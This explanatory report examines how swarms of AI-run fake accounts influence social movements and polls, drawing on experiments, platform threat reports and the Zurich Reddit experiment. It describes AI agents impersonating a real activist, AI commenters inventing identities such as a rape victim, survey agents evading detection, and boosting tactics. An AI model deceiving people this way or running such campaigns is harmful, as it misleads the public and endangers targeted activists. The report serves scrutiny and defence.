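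Being outnumbered affected the participants even though they knew they were talking to AI and so had good reason to doubt that three agents were independent sources. But the groups were small, and the number of agents made a significant difference on only one of the two topics, video games.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people into group chats with three agents. On questions of fact, participants' opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. Opinions moved less, and less consistently, on questions of value. Three opponents also write more opposing messages than one, so the study doesn't separate the effect of more voices from the effect of more argument. Some participants found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected coordination and became more attached to their original view, so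 fake accounts that seem scripted could strengthen the opinions they are meant to change.

In two other experiments, people didn't know which partners were AI. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, placed participants in a 25-position grid and had them pass statements about whether red meat causes disease from neighbor to neighbor. Participants chose and rewrote the statement they thought their group would most likely accept, so the task measured what they took to be the common view, not what they believed. When half the participants were AI agents, the final statements varied much less than in an all-human grid (a variance of 0.20 instead of 0.45), and the view that red meat is harmless disappeared. But the researchers ran each of these grids only once, and even repeated runs with AI alone gave results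 quite different from one another.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had mixed groups describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds and measured agreement by how similar the final descriptions were.

| Share of AI agents | Agreement compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 4% higher |

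When there were few agents, groups described the shape the way humans did, for example as a sitting rabbit. When agents made up 75% of the group, it adopted their way and talked about triangles and squares. In between, neither side fully adapted to the other. Unlike Centola's confederates, these agents had no goal beyond coordinating. When Chen and colleagues told agents making up 33.3% of a group to keep their own expressions, agreement fell by another 10%, but the agents' influence on the meaning of the descriptions more than doubled relative to their influence on the wording. Stubborn fake accounts might likewise make a community argue more without persuading it, which could be enough for an operator who wants to weaken a movement.

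### A name is easier to change than a conviction

Participants have little reason to care what a stranger's face is called, since both names are equally good and they lose money if they don't follow the group. Someone who thinks abortion is murder, or that banning it violates women's rights, gains little from agreeing with strangers and may feel ashamed of giving in. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment can make people more resistant to change. In their model, the minority has to be only slightly larger when people favor the established name, but a mild preference for a habit is very different from a moral belief.

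In *Opposing torture*, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) tested a moral belief directly. They told students who opposed torturing terrorism suspects that they were meeting four fellow students by computer before a group discussion. The four were fake, and either three or all four supported torture. Only 7 of the 170 students became suspicious.

On a scale from -3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support), the students' average position moved from -2.28 before the experiment to -0.20 when they answered in front of the group, and 80% softened their opposition. The average was almost the same (-0.23) when they answered again in private, so they weren't just being polite.

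Students with stronger moral convictions shifted less toward the majority, by about 0.3 points for each extra point of conviction on a five-point scale. One ally who slightly opposed torture reduced the shift by almost 0.9 points. In a 2021 review, Skitka describes moral convictions as "comparatively immune" to peer influence. The word "comparatively" matters because most of these students still shifted toward the majority.

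The experiment had no group without a fake majority, so some of the change may have other causes, although two points is a large change to attribute to them. The students also expected to meet these people within minutes, which creates more pressure than strangers in a feed do, and the researchers measured their opinions immediately. The effect of a single ally suggests another limit, because debates about *Roe* or Black Lives Matter include many real people on both sides. A fake crowd would probably have the most influence where it could drown out or drive away all the allies.

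### Bots in a simulated network

In a master's thesis, *Influencing Belief in LLM-Based Agent Networks* (2026), Burmester put bots into a small imitation of Twitter, where they tried to change what agents playing ordinary people thought about vaccination and climate change. A separate model, rather than the agents themselves, determined whether a post had persuaded them. It was trained on 46,846 threads from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people say when an argument has changed their mind.

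Opinions moved quickly at first and then leveled off. Bots that imitated scientific authority had the largest effect, and emotional ones did worse than the control conditions. Burmester could do only a few runs, so the ranking of the bots' styles is uncertain.

Using real cases of persuasion is better than asking a language model whether it has been persuaded, but the forum they come from attracts people who are open to persuasion. The model also judges how persuasive messages are. A crowd of fake accounts can send more messages, but the swarm argument depends on the pressure of being outnumbered, which the simulation has no obvious way to represent. If a programmer added a rule for that pressure, its strength would largely determine the result, so the strength has to be measured in experiments on people.

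Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how swarms of fake accounts behave, since defenders can't inspect an attacker's system. That is a good reason to study the accounts' tactics in simulations, but it doesn't extend to studying people's responses that way.

### What an operator could do to a movement

The most obvious tactic is to fake support, which could make a small cause look popular and encourage real people to join. But if anyone exposes the fake accounts, the cause's opponents can dismiss its genuine supporters as bots. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may even want people to discover their accounts, since the discovery spreads distrust. Such distrust would especially damage #MeToo, which relied on the large number of people taking part.

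Fake opposition could make a movement's supporters feel outnumbered even if it doesn't convince them that they are wrong. For example, an operator might target a local group that is deciding whether to hold a march, using a few dozen hostile accounts to make it seem that the whole neighborhood is opposed.

Fake extremists pretend to belong to the movement and say things that most of its members would reject, such as calling for violence against the police. They don't need to be a majority, because opponents can present one shocking post as typical. Lee and Lee warn of a related trick, in which an operator shows people extreme opposing arguments so that they hold more firmly to what they already believe. None of the experiments described here tests whether a few fake extremists can change what the public thinks of a movement.

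Harassment works by driving people out of the debate. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to flood politicians, journalists and dissidents with abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to their responses. By the time investigators can show that the abuse was automated, the target may have left public life. Losing a few of a movement's most active members would quiet much of its conversation. Others would also lose visible allies, whose presence made it easier to disagree with a majority in the torture experiment.

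### Fake people in opinion polls

In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues worry that journalists and officials who use social media to gauge public feeling could mistake a consensus manufactured by fake accounts for national opinion. A good poll ought to correct that mistake, provided its respondents are real people.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the agent evaded detection and its answers were indistinguishable from a person's. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

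Very few fake answers can reverse a close poll result. If 1,500 people split 51% to 49% on an abortion measure, the leading side is ahead by 30 people, and 31 fake respondents for the other side would reverse the result.

Survey researchers replied that Westwood had shown the problem is possible but not that it is happening. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) say that Westwood overstates the case and conflates different risks. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* argues that well-designed surveys on well-protected platforms can handle the problem. Their best supporting figure comes from a study, summarized in *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses on 12 survey platforms looked AI-generated.

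That figure should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, researchers can count only the AI respondents they recognize, and Westwood argues that good ones are hard to recognize. Second, some of the critics have a commercial interest. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two authors of the study work for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, although an outside expert called the analysis "rigorous". One author of the Rothschild reply also works there.

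The risk that fake accounts will change a poll's result depends heavily on how the pollster recruits people. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in survey. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's own panel each have one account and take fewer than two surveys a month, so a cheat would earn about $22. A political operator might not care about the money, but would still have trouble getting enough accounts onto the panel to change a result.

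People also cheat on surveys without AI. The Association for Psychological Science describes research that traced many apparent bots to people abroad who fill in surveys for money and often know little English. Novus' *Reflections from AAPOR 2026* (2026) discusses how both human fraud and bots can compromise online panels, and recounts how the pollster YouGov had to retract a finding about young churchgoers.

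Inventing poll results without surveying anyone can be even easier. In August 2026 an organization admitted to doing this as a "short-term social experiment". According to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026), at least one news outlet, some polling aggregators and a political candidate had already shared the numbers as real.

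## Have such accounts been used on real movements, and with what result?

Governments and paid operators have posed as members of real movements for at least ten years. Employees wrote the posts at first, but language models now do much of the writing, and in a few recent cases agents also opened the accounts and decided when to post. Most of the operations that companies and researchers have exposed reached few real people, and there is no good evidence that any of them changed what the public thinks of a movement.

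### Russian accounts on both sides of Black Lives Matter

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St. Petersburg that paid staff to pose as Americans online. Twitter linked 3,814 accounts to it. In *Acting the Part*, Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018) looked for the agency's accounts in the 2016 Twitter debate about Black Lives Matter and police shootings. They mapped who retweeted whom and found two separate communities, one supporting the movement and one opposing it. The agency had accounts in both. Some posed as Black activists and others as conservatives, and the researchers describe these personas as caricatures of each side.

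The agency's Facebook page "Blacktivist" had about 360,000 likes, more than the movement's own verified page, when CNN compared them in 2017. Lukito and Wells (2018), in *Most Major Outlets Have Used Russian Tweets as Sources for Partisan Opinion*, also found the agency's tweets in stories by 32 of the 33 American outlets they checked.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested whether the Twitter campaign had changed anyone's mind. They surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans more than once and checked which posts each respondent could have seen from the accounts they followed. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's posts, so the average person in that group received about 230 times as many as the average person outside it. In the last month of the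 election campaign, respondents could have seen an average of 4 of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

The researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. This is still the best evidence on what such an operation achieved, but a survey of this size could miss a small effect, and it covered only Twitter. Strong Republicans received most of the posts, so the result is little evidence of how the operation affected Black activists who mistook the agency's staff for allies. The survey also couldn't measure the effect on people who read the tweets in a newspaper.

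The agency targeted feminists too. *How Russian Trolls Helped Keep the Women's March Out of Lock Step* (Barry, 2022, *New York Times*) reports that 152 Russian accounts wrote about Linda Sarsour, a leader of the 2017 march. The march's leaders later split. The accounts may have contributed, but the leaders had real disagreements, and nobody knows whether they would have split anyway.

Much less is known about fake accounts in the debates over #MeToo and the end of *Roe*. In September 2022, three months after the Supreme Court's decision, Meta removed a Chinese network of 81 Facebook accounts that posed as Americans on both the left and the right and posted about abortion and guns, among other subjects. About 20 accounts followed the network's Pages. Researchers use software to flag probable bots in debates like these, but a flag doesn't show who ran an account or that it misled anyone.

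### From paid writers to agents

The Internet Research Agency needed hundreds of employees. The first clear benefit of language models for such organizations was publishing more with the same staff. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had started using AI. The site then published more, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

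In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for at least four clients. People set the political goals, but Claude's output determined whether a persona would like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The activist agent in HiSim works in much the same way. Anthropic reported that the personas had interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts and that none of their posts went viral. It thought the operation resembled a state campaign but couldn't confirm that any government was behind it.

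Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, describe a larger system. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the company seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University discussed the documents on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025). Lawfare, which publishes the podcast, says the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Its targets included Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election.

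Only the Hong Kong operation involves a protest movement, and it is the least likely to have used anything like a modern agent, because ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. GoLaxy told the *New York Times* that it had not built a bot network or done such work in Hong Kong. Even if the documents are genuine, GoLaxy's description of its own product is better evidence of what the company hoped to sell than of what the product achieved.

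In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported on campaigns in which agents built on Chinese open-weight models did far more of the work. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) summarizes the investigation. Hundreds of agents set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups. Two private Israeli companies ran others, although one, IntelEye, describes its work as defensive research.

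The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary people in large American cities. They posted popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticized the Republican Party. The accounts had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026, but some of those followers may also have been fake, and many may never have seen the political posts.

It is less clear how independent the agents were. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) says they handled "every stage" of a campaign, while The Express Tribune says they handled nearly the entire process and calls the campaigns "relatively crude." Both attribute the description to US officials. An agent that opens an account, writes posts and answers replies can still be following a plan that a person wrote, so the campaigns may fall short of what Schroeder and colleagues call a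 fully autonomous swarm.

Other evidence suggests that such agents are still unusual. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published a month before the *Times* investigation, covers networks that Meta removed mainly in the first half of the year. Every influence network in the report used generative AI in some way, even if only for profile photos, but Meta had not yet seen attackers use agents "extensively at scale."

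*More sophistication, less slop*, by the US contractor Two Six Technologies, reports that posts by fake Russian and Chinese accounts on X fell by half between 2024 and 2026. The company counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active fake accounts for each country throughout the period. It concludes that operators are mostly reusing old accounts and have not widely adopted agents to create new ones, either because they lack the skills or because X's defenses are too strong. But the company can count only the accounts it recognizes, so if operators had become better at hiding, its count of their posts could fall even while the real number rose.

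### Posing as activists

Some operators join an existing movement and try to change its message or learn about its members. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such operation and links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. At least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the group's political front.

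The operators had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was now this person, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

The same operation changed the slogan of Iran's 2022 protests, "Woman, Life, Freedom," to the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom." Its first Instagram posts deliberately left out the group's name, so readers could have mistaken the MEK's slogan for the protesters' own.

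Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. It put this operation in Category Two because the content appeared on several platforms, but only through the group's own media and accounts. The scale doesn't measure the danger to the people who were deceived. The operators used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and sorted potential targets by details that included their arrest history. An activist in Iran who confides in an operator posing as a friend can face serious consequences even if nobody else sees the conversation.

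Another operation urged Iranians to revolt. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found more than 50 fake X profiles that posted mainly from January 2025 onward. According to Schneier on Security's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025), some of the activity appears timed to match Israel's military campaign that June, and Israel was probably behind the operation. Iranians who oppose their government have plenty of their own reasons, so these accounts don't mean that Israel created the opposition.

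Iranian operators have also posed as activists. Meta removed a network that targeted mainly Nigeria and South Africa, with fake accounts posing as nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates. The operators used photos of local people, added activist symbols and posted in real activist groups on Facebook, where they promoted anti-Western views and opposed diplomatic ties with Israel. About 12,800 accounts followed the network's Pages.

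In Bangladesh, according to Anthropic, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false news stories supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. The stories attacked the party's opponents, including leaders of the student protests. A program requested the stories in batches, other software turned them into audio and video, and the process needed little supervision. The videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no sign that they had spread beyond the channels that posted them.

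Much of this work is now sold as a commercial service. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that seemed to take whichever side its clients paid for. The network sometimes rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. In Kenya, one operator asked Claude for batches of 50 political tweets meant to look like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same method to advertise shops. Activists who argue with accounts like these may be responding to paid marketers who have no opinion on the subject.

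The table compares the main operations for which there are figures.

| Operator and target | Accounts | What AI did | Audience | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial operator, several countries | More than 100 personas | Wrote comments and decided when personas should react | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no viral posts | Anthropic, in 2025 |
| French advertising agency, six continents | About 70 for news sites, more than 250 for comments | Wrote and rewrote at least 8,913 articles | Little visible engagement | Anthropic |
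| Turkish technology company, Malaysia | About 1,000 | Built the system for running accounts and rewrote news | No sign of spread to real communities | Anthropic |
| Israel-based operator for hire, eight countries | 215 on Facebook, 1,044 on Instagram | Wrote comments automatically to boost the main accounts | About 248,000 Instagram followers and 32,500 Page followers | Meta |
| State-backed Iranian group, US | Not stated | Handled nearly the whole process | Nearly 80,000 followers | US officials and researchers, through The Express Tribune |

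The Israel-based network had by far the most followers, though Meta's total doesn't show how many were real people. Its operators used a method they called "Mother-Child," in which a few main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organizations or activists, and many automated accounts commented on their posts to make them look popular.

The Malaysian figures have a similar problem. The operators' own software recorded millions of views for a senior official's account, but they had also asked for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. They were selling the service, so they had good reason to make the numbers look large.

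### The accounts that opposed data centers

The closest recent parallel to the debates in HiSim is the American argument over AI data centers, which opponents say strain the power grid and raise household electricity bills. Since June 2026, OpenAI and X have both reported that fake accounts, probably run from China, have taken part in this argument.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the first case, which it calls the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. People asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for short English comments and comic strips about electricity prices. OpenAI thinks these people worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Fake accounts posted the results on X next to links to real news stories.

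The operators also used ChatGPT to write code for logging in and managing posts on several platforms, but their work was much less automated than that of the agents the *New York Times* described, because people still requested the content. They also made some odd choices, such as the hashtag #datacentersuccess, which seems unlikely to attract people who oppose data centers.

OpenAI doesn't say how many fake accounts there were. It found no evidence of "meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity and doesn't claim that public opinion changed. A related Chinese campaign, which criticized American tariffs and technology policy, got the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale. Accounts connected to it also spread false claims that ChatGPT had exposed users' data, so OpenAI was investigating attacks on itself as well as on the industry's data centers.

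In late August, X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that 200 of them had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate over American AI and energy policy. Saying that China used 200,000 bots against data centers would therefore overstate the number by a factor of a thousand.

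According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026), X did not say who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people they reached or what the other 199,800 were doing. Many of those may have been doing very little. Meta recently found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use. If much of X's total also consisted of dormant accounts held for later use, that would also help explain why Two Six Technologies counted far fewer active Chinese accounts.

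The announcements from OpenAI and X may also describe the same operation. The accounts made similar arguments about ordinary households subsidizing AI companies and used similar cartoons, and OpenAI had found its examples on X. Neither company has established a connection, but until one is ruled out, it is safer not to count the announcements as evidence of two independent campaigns.

Even if X is right about every account, we can learn little from its findings about why Americans oppose data centers. Operators who want attention will choose subjects that people already care about, so fake accounts are likely to appear in popular movements whether or not they helped make them popular. X itself called the debate "legitimate." TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) notes in its headline that many Americans already shared these fears, and TechRadar adds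 that real data support many of the concerns about electricity.

The opposition was also well organized before either announcement. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks disputes over data centers, had counted 142 local groups in 24 states by March 2025. A few hundred accounts on X probably don't explain these groups, which formed around particular building sites, often over noise, water and land in their own towns. But X hasn't published the dates of the accounts' first posts, so an early influence is possible.

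To show that the accounts made a difference, a researcher would need their posts, the dates and a record of who saw them. The researcher could then check whether real people repeated an argument after seeing it from a fake account, or whether the accounts only copied arguments that were already spreading. Twitter used to share such data. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalls that her former group, the Stanford Internet Observatory, published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and of removed accounts between 2019 and 2024. In some of them, an alarming network turned out to have almost no audience.

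Both companies have reasons to emphasize foreign involvement, because OpenAI needs data centers and X belongs to the same business group as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which builds them. An announcement that Chinese bots oppose data centers makes the real opponents look foolish or disloyal, even if it also calls their concerns legitimate. TechRadar reports that Republicans have called on the FBI to investigate anti-data-center sentiment as a Chinese psychological operation. Their suspicion could hurt the movement more than the 200 accounts helped it.

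None of this means the companies invented the accounts. OpenAI published screenshots and described the evidence for its conclusions. One conclusion was that the campaign had achieved little, which weakens the case for treating it as a major threat. X's statement is less detailed, so readers have to rely much more on X's word.

### More posts, but how much influence?

AI has made influence operations cheaper to run. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that campaigns using AI had become faster and larger. Researchers had also expected them to become more sophisticated, but the report's subtitle calls their output "AI slop." Two Six Technologies describes nearly the opposite trend, toward fewer posts and better methods. Both companies may be right about the operations they follow, since one operator can use AI to produce more content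 while another uses it to choose targets or plan a campaign.

More or better posts would not necessarily persuade more people. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, published in October 2026, DiResta accepts that generative AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns but considers the campaigns' effect on public opinion an open question. Her earlier article reports that six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterms produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) got no likes. If these networks had used a model to produce more tweets, most of the additional ones might also have got no likes.

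DiResta has a stake in this argument, because she wants governments and platforms to support the kind of research she used to do. But her numbers come from data that Twitter shared with outside researchers, and those numbers fit what the companies report about newer operations. Anthropic found that most of the content it uncovered in 2026 drew little or no real engagement. The operations with the widest reach used state media, including radio and television, which already had audiences.

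The companies' reports are not a representative sample, though. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, sees only people who use Claude and can't directly track an operation once its content is published. By banning operators early, it may also have kept some from finding an audience. Meta concludes that its detection methods still work, but it bases this on the networks it caught. A successful operation that ran on an open-weight model and avoided detection would not appear in either company's report.

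US officials also had an interest in publicizing the Iranian campaign, because it criticized the party in power in Washington during a year when the two countries were at war. But they also described campaigns by companies in Israel, an American ally, which makes it less likely that they were only trying to embarrass enemies. A few weeks before the November midterms, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that officials and researchers feared similar tactics in the election, but that it wasn't clear anyone was using them there.

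The best evidence that propaganda can matter without changing beliefs comes from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University followed 11 of its invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One had him buying a Bugatti sports car, and another had his wife spending a million dollars on Cartier jewelry. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, they explain that almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so they could measure how far a story had spread by counting posts that contained both words:

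share of the conversation = posts that mention Zelenskyy and the story's keyword ÷ all posts that mention Zelenskyy

In the week after a story appeared, this share averaged about 8% on X. Linvill says any marketing company would be proud of that figure. He argues that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing their minds, partly because politicians may mistake the conversation for public opinion.

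An 8% share can include posts that mock or correct the story, since they contain the same keywords, so it doesn't show that 8% of users believed it. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than most. Storm-1516 relied heavily on influencers who already had followers, so its success is weak evidence of what new accounts run by agents could achieve.

The method would be hard to apply to a social movement. Nobody else was talking about Zelenskyy and Cartier, but thousands of Americans were already complaining about data centers and electricity bills. A fake activist who repeats what real activists say uses no distinctive word to count. Counting posts therefore wouldn't show whether an operation that supports a movement had a large effect or none.

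Some operators get other people to publish their work instead of finding their own followers. Langmoen, in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, examines one of several fake journalists that Iranian operators created with ChatGPT. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), there were seven, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of their articles. The operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. A Russian operation in the same OpenAI report used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and had a front organization in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the operation's claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

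## When does research with simulated people become manipulation?

Research with simulated people becomes manipulation when researchers use false identities to influence real people who never agreed to take part, even if the researchers sincerely want to learn something. Psychologists sometimes deceive volunteers, as in the torture experiment with its four invented students, but those volunteers know they are in a study. Closed simulations don't deceive anyone, but they can still wrong the people they copy or help somebody plan a campaign.

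### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly joined these debates through dozens of accounts, as Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. In their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers describe how they produced each comment:

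1. A model rejected posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023.
2. The program randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.
3. Language models drafted 16 replies.
4. Another model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament.
5. An account posted the winner after a random delay of at least 10 minutes. A researcher reviewed the comments to keep out harmful or unethical content.

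| Condition | What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% (12% to 23%) |
| Personalized | The post and the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments | 18.0% (13% to 25%) |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% (5% to 14%) |
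| Human users | | 2.7% (2% to 3%) |

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments, which presumably include the accounts' answers to people who replied to them.

The researchers don't mention in their summary that the accounts invented life stories. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the forum's moderators found accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Even if the last account made a sound argument, anyone who read it would also have come away believing that at least one Black man held that view, based on a man who did not exist.

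The university's ethics committee had approved the study. The researchers told the forum's moderators about it, and the moderators informed the forum on April 26, 2025, and complained to the university. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation," according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and one moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had also broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

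The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the accounts had argued only with people who asked for opposing views. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. The invented rape victim passed this check, so they seem to have paid more attention to what the comments argued than to who claimed to be writing them.

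The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first refused to block publication, arguing that the project had produced important insights and that risks such as trauma were "minimal." Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, which works only if its members trust that they are arguing with people. A review that considers harm to one participant at a time can easily miss this damage, because a forum can lose its members' trust even if no one is traumatized.

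Reddit suspended the accounts. Its chief legal officer called the study "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The university then said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

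### Why the persuasion result is hard to interpret

The AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, but that figure depends on which posts the researchers counted. They excluded every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. People may be more likely to delete a post when the discussion goes badly, and such discussions are the least likely to produce a delta.

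If the three conditions were equal in size, the accounts earned about 70 deltas on the 478 posts. If they earned none on the deleted posts, their success rate over all 1,061 would be about 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human rate, so deletions alone probably don't explain the whole result. But the researchers don't say whether the human rate also leaves out deleted posts, so readers can't tell how large the advantage was.

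The human average also includes comments that people wrote with little effort, while the accounts posted only the best of 16 drafts. The researchers partly answer this objection by comparing the accounts with experts, defined as users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The generic comments did better than about 96% of these experts. The result held when the researchers adjusted for how quickly each comment appeared.

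It is less clear why the comments worked. The invented life stories were not one of the three conditions, so the experiment can't show whether they made the comments more persuasive. That would have required comparing similar comments with and without a false identity. The researchers therefore used the study's most objectionable form of deception without learning whether it had any effect.

The next most intrusive step, guessing people's personal details from their old posts, raised the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points. The intervals are so wide that the true benefit could easily be zero. This agrees with the laboratory studies in which tailored messages did little better than generic ones.

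A delta is also only a modest sign of persuasion. Posters award it for reconsidering or modifying a view, which can mean accepting a single point. Nobody asked them weeks later what they believed. The experiment is good evidence that AI comments can win credit for a good argument in a forum that rewards good arguments. It is much weaker evidence about how such comments affect hostile or uninterested readers elsewhere, or how long any change of mind lasts.

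The researchers also report that users never raised concerns that the comments came from an AI. This may be the most useful finding for an operator of fake accounts, since it suggests that the accounts could have kept posting for much longer.

### IntelEye's thousand accounts

The Zurich researchers were at least clearly doing research, but it is disputed whether IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, is doing the same. The *New York Times* included IntelEye in its September 2026 investigation of agent-run campaigns, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). Former employees of NSO Group, a spyware company that the United States has blacklisted, founded IntelEye in 2023.

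In a syndicated version of the *Times* story, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), an unnamed US security official said that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, which replied to posts about Israel's coming national elections. Some of their posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek told the *Times* that the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and had been doing defensive research with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of his account, the company bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, with little success. *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026), published by the Israeli news site Walla, also reports that the company confirmed using DeepSeek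 and described the work as defensive.

The two sides therefore agree that agents ran fake accounts on real platforms, but they disagree about the purpose and about where the accounts came from. The platforms could probably settle where the accounts came from, because they know when each one was opened and whether somebody else had used it before. The purpose is harder to establish, but some kinds of evidence would help.

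| Evidence | What would suggest research | What would suggest a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A plan written before the accounts started posting | It names what the company will measure and when it will stop | It names the voters to reach or the result to achieve |
| Payment | IntelEye paid for the work itself, or a security client did | A party, a candidate or their allies paid |
| What the company recorded | How many accounts the platforms caught, and how fast | Which messages moved voters |
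| The posts on each side | Similar numbers, quality and audiences | Better arguments or larger audiences for one side |
| What happened afterward | The company gave the platforms a list of accounts and its findings | The accounts stayed active or moved on to another subject |

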